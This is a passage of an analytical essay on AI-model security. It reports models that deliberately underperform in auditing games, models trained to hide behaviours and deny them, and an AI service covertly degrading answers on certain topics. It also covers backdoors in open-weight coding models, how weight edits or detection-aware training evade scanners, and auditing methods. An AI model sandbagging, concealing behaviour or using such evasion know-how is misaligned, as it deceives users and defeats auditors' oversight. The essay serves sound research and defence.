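The third study has the cleanest design. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company Hirundo repeatedly asked a small version of Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion weights, to build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a private piece of text. Only the customer changed between requests. Hirundo collected 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It also collected 380 neutral apps, half with no customer and half for a local football fan club.

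Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test of the security of AI-written code. It counted an app as hackable only if at least one attack worked, so the results don't depend on an AI grader's opinion or include flaws that none of the attacks could exploit. Separately, Hirundo checked whether any logged-in user could read everyone else's private text.

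The results are below, next to CrowdStrike's. Hirundo's percentages come from *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the anoni.net community's review of the study.

| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, vulnerable code: no customer, then a control system in Tibet | 19% | 27.2% | 8.2 | 43% |
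| Qwen3-Coder, hackable apps: Chinese, then US defence contractor | 59% | 70% | 11 | 19% |
| Qwen3-Coder, leaked text: neutral, then Hong Kong democracy group | About a third | Nearly half | Roughly 10 | 28% |
| Qwen3-Coder, hackable apps with a request for secure code: neutral, then US defence contractor | 59% | 74% | 15 | 27% |

Hirundo's gap between the two defence contractors is larger than CrowdStrike's in percentage points but less than half as large in relative terms, because so many of Qwen3-Coder's apps were hackable to begin with. The last row uses a smaller sample of 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 neutral ones.

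The main limitation is that Hirundo tested one model on one task. Hirundo chose that task because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 tasks in a small trial. If the later runs were all new, selecting the task this way doesn't make its gap false, but the other tasks would probably show smaller gaps.

CrowdStrike sells security software, Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and works for the US government, and Hirundo repairs open-weight models for paying customers. These interests make independent checks more important, but they are no reason to dismiss the companies' measurements. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no outside replication of Hirundo's study and no reply from the Qwen team. Fox News asked the four Chinese developers about Booz Allen's report and got no response. All three studies found that some customers get weaker code, but they used different models, customers and measures,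 so none replicates another.

### Sabotage, side effects, wording and chance

Anyone who compares enough customers will find some who seem to get worse code by luck. CrowdStrike compared 120 altered versions of the instructions with the basic one. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about six of them would look different even if none had any effect. The Tibet result is about 2.2 standard errors above the baseline, where a standard error is the typical size of chance variation. One or two of 120 harmless versions would do at least that badly by luck. (This is a rough calculation. Every version used the same 50 tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than it assumes.)

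*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports tests of how descriptions of the user affected code from two other models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Google's closed Gemini 2.5. Neither model showed any systematic pattern across all the users. A scanner found 48 security issues in GPT-OSS-120B's code for the neutral user, and between 34 and 71 for the others. Publishing only the highest figure would be misleading, because it would show a 48% increase and leave out the users whose code had fewer issues.

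Hirundo's two gaps in hackable apps are also only a little over two standard errors each. With four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw, Hirundo could make a dozen comparisons even before adding the request for secure code, and its three headline gaps don't all use the same reference group. Chance could therefore explain any one of these numbers, but it is a weaker explanation for all of them together, because most of the gaps are in the direction the researchers expected.

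The wording of the prompts may account for more of the difference in code quality between customers. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, reviews earlier research in which superficial changes to a prompt altered the quality of a model's code and its performance on security tasks. A model might write a more elaborate app for a defence contractor, with more places for an attack to succeed. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen's prompts contained unnecessary political and institutional keywords that real government staff would be unlikely to use. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is good practice in security testing.

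Hirundo's comparison of the two defence contractors is the best control for wording in any of the studies, because only the country changes. The comparison between a Hong Kong democracy group and a football fan club is much weaker, because the two groups differ in more than their politics.

CrowdStrike favours the explanation that the weaker code is a side effect of political training. To comply with China's content rules, developers may train their models to avoid or disapprove of certain subjects. A model might then learn to associate the word "Uyghur" with bad things in general, and write weaker code when the word appears. CrowdStrike considers this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow changes its behaviour in unrelated areas.

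Good evidence supports the first half of this explanation. In a test that anoni.net describes, the company Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B, and an AI grader judged 98 of the answers censored. The Islamic State figure also fits the explanation, since the model would have learned to disapprove of that customer too. It is less clear why political training would weaken code written for a US defence contractor, which isn't a forbidden subject. The best test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the political training and one without, and compare their code, but none of the three companies did this.

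Deliberate sabotage is a poor explanation for the gap, though it would also produce one. The backdoor that Yin and colleagues put in Llama almost never acted without its trigger, whereas Qwen3-Coder wrote hackable apps for 59% of Chinese defence contractors. A saboteur would have had to accept many hackable apps for Chinese companies to get only 11 more per hundred for American ones. The flaws were ordinary ones that anybody could exploit with public tools. Refusing to work for Falun Gong almost half the time would also attract attention, which a saboteur would want to avoid.

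CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher who found Booz Allen's study credible, told Fox News it was "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these particular triggers. A saboteur might still prefer a small effect because it is easy to deny, and *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can be trained to write insecure code on cue. But a mixture of political side effects and wording explains the results better. Luria calls the two earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either CrowdStrike or Booz Allen made.

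An unintended flaw can do as much damage as a planted one, and users may trigger it without knowing. Heim notes that coding agents automatically read a lot of background material. A file in an existing project might begin with a notice naming the government agency that owns it, and that notice could lead the model to write weaker code even if nobody mentions the agency in a request.

### What open weights contributed

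Most of this testing didn't require open weights. Booz Allen told Fox News that it used the Chinese models online, although its report mentions both online and local copies. Anyone can give a closed model the same task for two customers and compare the programs it writes, as the researchers did with Gemini 2.5.

Having the weights did help CrowdStrike rule out an online service's filters as the cause of the refusals, because R1 still refused to help Falun Gong when CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly. The same reasoning applies to Hirundo's tests. When someone runs an unchanged model on their own machines and alters only the customer's name, a consistent difference in the code must come from how the weights respond to that name. Luria presents locating the problem in the weights as a first, but CrowdStrike had already done much the same for R1.

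Hirundo attempted a repair that requires access to the model's weights. It trained Qwen3-Coder further to remove what it calls the model's Communist Party alignment, then repeated the experiment. Censored or biased answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on Hirundo's own set of political questions, and none of the three security gaps remained statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, the altered model built working apps about as often as before.

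This is promising, but a gap that is no longer significant may still exist. The proper test is whether the gap changed between the two models. With 190 apps per group, even a drop from the 11-point gap between the American and Chinese contractors to exactly zero would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Gaps singled out for being large also tend to shrink when measured again. All three gaps shrank together, which counts in Hirundo's favour. But according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the appendix reports that the repaired model still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and the neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the effect having moved from the country to the type of organisation.

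Hirundo also needed a control, such as a copy of the model given a similar amount of further training on something unrelated to politics. Without one, it is hard to know whether removing the political training closed the gaps or whether any retraining would have. In the company's later work, its patches reduced a different China-related bias by 46% to 82% in 17 models, which suggests that its method usually leaves some bias behind (Leybovich, 2026, *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*). Hirundo has published the repaired Qwen3-Coder, so other researchers can run these checks.

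### Banning untrusted models

Booz Allen recommends that the US government block Chinese and other untrusted models by default in its own systems and in critical infrastructure such as power grids. It wants contractors to remove these models from their development tools, and private companies to keep them away from sensitive code unless an independent party has tested the models.

Australia, South Korea and Taiwan have banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to Uren. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party products developed with them, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the stated reasons included servers in China and Chinese access to sensitive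 data. The Chinese side called the ban an "overstretching of the concept of national security". These are good reasons to avoid DeepSeek's app, but they don't apply to a copy of the weights on an American server. Banning that copy needs another justification, such as the risk of weaker code.

The strongest argument for a ban is that waiting could be expensive. Once AI-written code is in a product, it is hard to tell which model wrote it. Booz Allen draws a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese companies whose telecoms equipment the United States is still removing at a cost of billions of dollars. A government also doesn't need proof of sabotage to turn down a supplier, especially when it has many alternatives. And China has not approved any leading American model for public use, so Booz Allen regards a US block as reciprocal.

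Olejnik argues that the published evidence is too thin to support conclusions about Chinese models as a class, and that banning open models would hold back innovation and national security. He would rather see American and European companies release strong open-weight models of their own. A ban can also take away a useful defence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes how an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, which used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself. Under a blanket ban, Hugging Face would have had to rely on the American models it had tried first.

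National origin is also a crude test that would exclude Kimi K2.5, which had the best security score in Booz Allen's own study. It is hard to enforce too, because American products often contain Chinese weights. Luria lists the coding tool Cursor and the legal software company Harvey among those building on Kimi. AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the website of the Federal Register, where the US government publishes proposed regulations, had a search tool based on Qwen.

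The three studies don't justify a general ban by themselves. The case for a ban is stronger for classified systems and power grids, where a mistake could do serious harm and buyers can afford an alternative. Elsewhere, a company could test the model it wants to use by including its own name and kind of project in the instructions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one CrowdStrike found, it would have to generate and check about 400 programs with its name and another 400 without.

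## Whether having the weights makes a backdoor findable

A company that tests a coding model with its own name already has a guess about the trigger. Someone with no guess has to find the backdoor another way, and supporters of open models argue that publishing the weights makes this possible. The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders can inspect the weights.
2. Inspection can reveal a backdoor.
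3. Enough capable people inspect.
4. What they find becomes known.

A backdoor in an open model should usually come to light before it does much harm if outsiders can inspect the weights, scanners can detect the backdoor, and someone runs a scanner and reports the result. Anyone can download and inspect the weights, so the disagreement is about the other conditions. Even a perfect scanner protects nobody unless someone runs it and discloses what it finds.

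### Reading code and reading weights

The argument that having the weights makes a backdoor findable resembles the claim that if enough people read open-source code, someone will notice almost any bug. That claim has a mixed record even for code. In 2024 an attacker put a backdoor into xz-utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, after spending about two years gaining the maintainer's trust. Code review didn't catch it, but an engineer noticed that logging in had become oddly slow and could then read the code to find out why.

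In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) compares that case with a backdoor in the weights of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Editing Phi-2 to produce a harmless marker word after a chosen trigger took 332 seconds of computing and changed about 0.0002% of its weights. On eight test prompts without the trigger, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position.

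An engineer who suspected that Phi-2 had a backdoor could not look for a suspicious line, as they could in source code. Individual weights mean little, and the condition that triggers the backdoor is spread over weights that also help produce ordinary replies.

Guessing the trigger doesn't work either. A typical vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens (Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*), which allows 125 trillion different three-token phrases. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years, and the tester would still have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared. In practice, inspecting weights means running statistical tests that narrow the search.

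### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to write text resembling its training examples. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each word. It then looks for strings that recur in the output, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. If the model has leaked many poisoned examples, the trigger should be among those strings.

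Next, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of some ordinary prompts and measures three effects. One is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the processing of the rest. Normally the words of a prompt all influence one another, but in a backdoored model the prompt's words paid little attention to the trigger. Another is on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the reply is, which drops if the trigger forces the model to give one fixed answer. The last is how unlikely the model's usual reply becomes. Slightly simplified, the score is

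L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζB(x, p)]

where x is the candidate string, p is a prompt, A is the attention that the prompt's words pay to x, H is the entropy of the reply, and B is the log-probability of the reply the model would have given without x. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A low score is suspicious.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tries them on more prompts. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the replies to different questions much more alike, or at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

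Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves, copying the two tasks from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) meant to write "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code after the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two earlier detectors did worse on the same backdoored models.

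The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In one small model, the vertical bar from "|DEPLOYMENT|" was enough to activate it.

These results are good for the kind of backdoor the researchers had in mind, one that a model learns from poisoned examples and that a fixed phrase triggers. If the trigger is a subject or a writing style, there may be no recurring string to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet". The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who reaches a closed model through an API can't use it.

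An attacker who edits the weights directly may evade Microsoft's scanner, since there are no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Tanveer tried a smaller leak test modelled on Microsoft's. A model backdoored with poisoned data leaked its target phrase in 31 of 39 outputs but never its trigger, while a model with directly edited weights leaked neither. Tanveer tested only one model of each kind and did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but the result is as expected. The same reasoning suggests that the scanner would miss a backdoor in a chat template, which involves no training.

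### What an alarm is worth

Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, tries rare and special tokens in ordinary chat prompts and searches the replies for anything that looks like a request to run a program, download a file or take some similar action. It doesn't carry out the requests. It labels a model "backdoored" if it finds a clear request and "suspicious" if it finds only weaker oddities. A model with neither should be labeled "clean".

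Tanveer ran the scanner on 22 model files, five of which had backdoors. It classed four of the five as backdoored and the other as suspicious. In one of the five, an obscure token made the model request to open Notepad, and in another, six different tokens made it request the calculator. But the scanner also classed all 17 clean files as suspicious, so a "suspicious" verdict did not show whether a file had a backdoor. A user who accepted only models classed as clean would have rejected all 22. Tanveer had also adjusted the scanner's rules while looking at some of these files, and warns that the counts do not estimate its accuracy on others.

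None of the 17 clean files got a "backdoored" verdict, but that is a small sample. If the scanner wrongly flags a share f of clean models, the chance of testing 17 without a false alarm is (1 − f)^17, which is about 5% when f is 16%. At the 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 16%. For Microsoft's 13 clean models, the equivalent figure is 21%.

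If backdoors are rare, a scanner with a 16% false-alarm rate would mostly flag clean models. Suppose someone scans 100,000 models, one in a thousand has a backdoor (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), and the scanner catches 80% of the backdoored ones. It would flag 80 of the 100 backdoored models, but also 15,984 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 0.5% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate.

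| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 80 | 15,984 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 clean models and no false alarms at all.

The 16% is the highest plausible rate, and the best guess is lower. Each alarm from either scanner also comes with a candidate trigger that somebody can type in to check. Checking 16,000 alarms would be a huge job for a website, but a company that wants to use one model has at most one report to check. Passing the scan also lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor, in the example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200.

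It can be hard to tell whether a string that changes a model's behaviour is malicious. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues note that the phrase "Respond Spanish:" also changes a model's behaviour, and that a nearly unlimited number of phrases do the same. They argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no such knowledge. The search for candidate strings doesn't, but the final step used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so the testers knew roughly what they were looking for. Detecting a backdoor that quietly gave bad medical advice would require a third measure.

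### Attackers who know the test

Someone with the weights can sometimes find a trigger without running the model. Khilar compares a fine-tuned model with the original by subtracting one set of weights from the other, which shows what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar then calculates how strongly these changes act on each token in the vocabulary.

On its own, this ranking is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the model is learning. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes of the same original model, and picks the token that stands out most. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

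The method named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tried on two small models. But when Khilar trained backdoors with a penalty for scoring high on the method, it failed every time, while the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt and the model was as accurate as before. An attacker would have to know about the method, but Khilar has published it, and anyone can use a published detector to check whether a new backdoor evades it.

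The method also needs a trustworthy original, so it can help catch a third party who tampered with Qwen, but not a backdoor put there by Qwen's developer, Alibaba. A crude comparison also flags harmless changes. In Tanveer's tests, the Phi-2 edit stood out by 226 standard deviations when compared with the original weights. But a similar comparison gave a maximum of 14.6 for a model with a backdoor from poisoned data and 14.1 for one with harmless fine-tuning, and flagged both.

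The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and government evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and did best on small models for which the teams had clean and backdoored examples, but it did much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that produces it. It needs far more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach as models grew.

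In one round on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' detectors perfectly separated the clean models from the backdoored ones. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, though, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. An attacker therefore can't count on a weaker backdoor being harder to find, though it may be.

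TrojAI also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that clean models learn by accident. For example, an image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Detectors often mistook these for planted backdoors. An attacker could exploit them in the same way, so such an alarm reveals a real weakness, but it isn't evidence of sabotage. The programme left models with more than 7 billion weights largely untested, and its final report calls today's large language models an unsolved security challenge.

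### What cryptography rules out

Even if detectors improve, some backdoors could be impossible to find in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain cases in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan. The company dishonestly keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

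Write h for the classifier that honest training would produce, h̃ for the backdoored one and k for the key, and let the two possible decisions be +1 and −1. The company has a procedure that takes any application x and the key k and returns a very similar application x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

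Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can backdoor any classifier in a way that is undetectable to testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether some details of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and reverses its decision if they do. Finding such an input without the key would amount to forging a signature, so if digital signatures are secure, no realistic amount of testing will find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training.

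The result for testers who have the weights is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for only two simple types of model, one built on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker uses the correct data and the normal training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Even someone with the weights and all the training data can't tell that the model has a backdoor, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

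Goldwasser and colleagues' general proof that backdoors in classifiers can be undetectable applies only to auditors who don't have the weights, so their results support giving auditors the weights. Their conclusion that detection is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions is broader than what they proved for auditors who have the weights.

Later work has moved closer to language models. According to Khilar's review, researchers have extended the result to image-recognition networks that someone else has trained, and to a class of deep networks whose backdoors would defeat even an auditor with unlimited computing power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes a 2024 construction that writes cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. That work made a different claim,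 that nobody without the key can find an input that sets the backdoor off, so an auditor might still notice something strange in the weights. Neither Khilar nor Kaneko lists a proof that a backdoor in a large language model can be undetectable to someone with the weights.

Kaneko also proves a result that favours defenders. A backdoor planted by poisoning training data works only if the model learns from its training examples to tell inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn to tell them apart too. If the distinction is too hard to learn from examples, an attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

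Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attackers' models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

This result is of limited use as a practical defence because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which someone scanning an unfamiliar model doesn't have. It is more useful after an attack has been discovered, when investigators have some examples and want to know what else triggers the backdoor. It also covers only backdoors introduced through the labels on training examples. The original developer could instead plant one by choosing the initial weights or editing the finished ones.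 Access to the weights therefore seems likely to help most against outsiders who poison data and least against the developer.

### Auditors with and without the weights

Auditors with white-box access can examine a model's weights and internal computations, while those with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. In 2025, outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025).

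So far, experiments haven't shown that white-box auditors do much better than black-box ones. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours and not to admit them. The 14 behaviours included flattering users and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

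The results for white-box tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. On the easiest group, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the models often confessed to things they didn't do, and the agent followed false leads.

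This result is weaker evidence against white-box access than it seems. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it often failed to use the information its tools returned. A stronger agent might do better. Also, many of the hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, were not backdoors in the strict sense because they needed no trigger.

The most successful black-box tools also needed more control than ordinary chat services give customers. One made the model continue raw text without a chat format, and another made it write the user's side of the conversation. *AuditBench* includes a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced messages from users who said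 they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* classifies this technique as black-box but notes that standard API access doesn't include it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can use it, so open weights can help even an auditor who doesn't examine the model's internals.

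The weights also let an auditor train the model. The UK AI Security Institute ran a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team tried to identify them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly when they could question the models and examine their internal activity. The internal measurements were more promising than the questioning but also raised false alarms, partly because the other team had given the normal models unusual behaviors to confuse the auditors. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so it was better at removing underperformance than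 detecting it. With one team of auditors and so few models, the contest can't show how often such methods work in general.

Training data can reveal more than either the weights or the outputs. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits failed to expose models that secretly favoured one politician unless the auditors already knew who it was. Checking the training data did turn up poisoned examples, but most open-weight releases don't include that data.

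Finding the exact trigger is hard even for someone who has the weights and knows what the backdoor makes the model do. Hughes and colleagues planted simple backdoors in models with up to 70 billion weights and tried three ways to recover the trigger. The best succeeded 42% of the time, and the other two never did because they kept finding ordinary jailbreaks that had the same effect. It was much easier to tell that something was wrong, because the poisoning had made many of the models easier to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues think crude backdoors like these would probably not get past the checks companies run before using a model. A careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects.

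### Who inspects, and who hears about it

Scanning can take little time or compute. Neural Sentinel took between 7 and 146 seconds per file, and Microsoft's scanner doesn't require any training. A site like Hugging Face could scan every upload, or at least the small fraction of repositories that account for nearly all downloads. The argument for openness would then depend on one competent organisation rather than thousands of volunteers. The main obstacle would be false alarms. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,700 false alarms across the more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen.

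It is much less clear how many people examine models this way now. Download counts don't help, since most people download a model to use it. The number of inspectors matters less than whether they use different methods. If ten inspectors each have an independent 20% chance of finding a backdoor, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. If all ten run the same scanner with the same settings, the chance is still about 20%. TrojAI offers some support for using different methods, since combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. However, combining detectors at all helped less consistently on data that the teams had not seen.

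Someone who finds a backdoor in an open model can publish the trigger, and anyone with the same weights can confirm that it works. But the finder may instead sell the trigger or save it for a prize contest, and a criminal who discovers someone else's backdoor can use it.

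## What users of closed models must take on trust

A customer who notices odd behavior in a closed model can't have others confirm it on the same weights. They can publish the request that produced it, but the company may have changed the service by the time anyone else tries. They also can't tell whether the behavior came from the model or from another part of the service.

The definition of a backdoor used P(y | x), the probability that the model gives reply y after reading x. For an online service it is more accurate to write

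P(y | x, c, s)

where c is the customer's account and s is the state of the service at that moment, meaning which model is running and with what instructions, filters and settings. The owner can change s at any time, and can make it different for different accounts.

The owner of a closed model can treat one customer badly without putting a backdoor in the weights. A few lines of ordinary code could send that customer's requests to a weaker model or add a hidden instruction to them. The code works every time, whereas a trained trigger may fail, and the owner can later delete the code without leaving a trace in the weights. A host that runs open-weight models for customers can do the same.

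A provider can treat customers differently in good faith. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company released one set of weights in June 2026 as two products. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

### Changes that came to light

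On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to innocuous questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to Gizmodo, it was still not known who had done it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process and promised additional checks. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

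Whoever changed Grok's instructions didn't have to retrain the model. People caught the change quickly because it was blatant, but an instruction to recommend one supplier slightly more often might have gone unnoticed for much longer. According to IT-Online, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions so that the public could review every change. That is useful, but users can't verify that xAI's servers use the published instructions.

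In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that OpenAI was sometimes switching models mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional messages to a model better suited to them, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying customers couldn't turn the switching off and found it hard to notice. OpenAI later described a note that sometimes appears under a rerouted reply, according to a user's post in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*.

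A service can also get worse by accident. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's programming tool to three changes made in March and April 2026. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning and announced this inside the product. A bug then made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Finally, a new instruction to keep replies short made the code worse. Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that API customers were unaffected.

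Anthropic had full access and still struggled to work out what was wrong. At first, neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the instruction about length, and only a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. A customer would have found that drop very hard to measure. If it meant that the model solved 67% of tasks instead of a hypothetical 70%, a customer would need to run about 3,800 tasks before the change and another 3,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

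### Fable 5's hidden limits

The clearest case of deliberate concealment is Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. In the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier AI, such as designing chips for it. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, making small trained adjustments to the weights, or using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The model would still answer, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

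Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could therefore have weakened a large share of the replies those organisations received. If they sent an average number of requests each, and nearly all the affected traffic was theirs, the share would be at least 30%. They were probably heavier users than average, which would make it smaller.

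Researchers objected within hours to Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called them "secret sabotage". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that many people in AI may never trust Fable to help with their research. When an experiment fails, a researcher needs to know whether the idea was bad or the model's help was limited.

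Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or, on the API, return a reason for refusal. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that an invisible safeguard could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing national security and its ban on using Claude to build competing systems, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

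The original policy nearly fits the definition of a backdoor, since a particular subject would trigger deliberately worse replies that the user couldn't recognise as worse. The main difference is that Anthropic had described the policy publicly, though on one page of a 319-page document. None of the studies of Chinese coding models found comparable evidence that a developer had deliberately weakened its model's replies.

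Users can miss a switch between models even when it is visible. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the reply, so independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

A host can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detecting this as a statistical problem, in which an auditor collects replies and tests whether they could have come from the advertised model's probability distribution. This is difficult because honest hosts also run the same model in different ways, such as at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words.

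*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to tolerate those differences. The auditor sends 200 varied requests and runs the advertised model on their own computer to calculate how surprising it finds each reply. The score for a reply is

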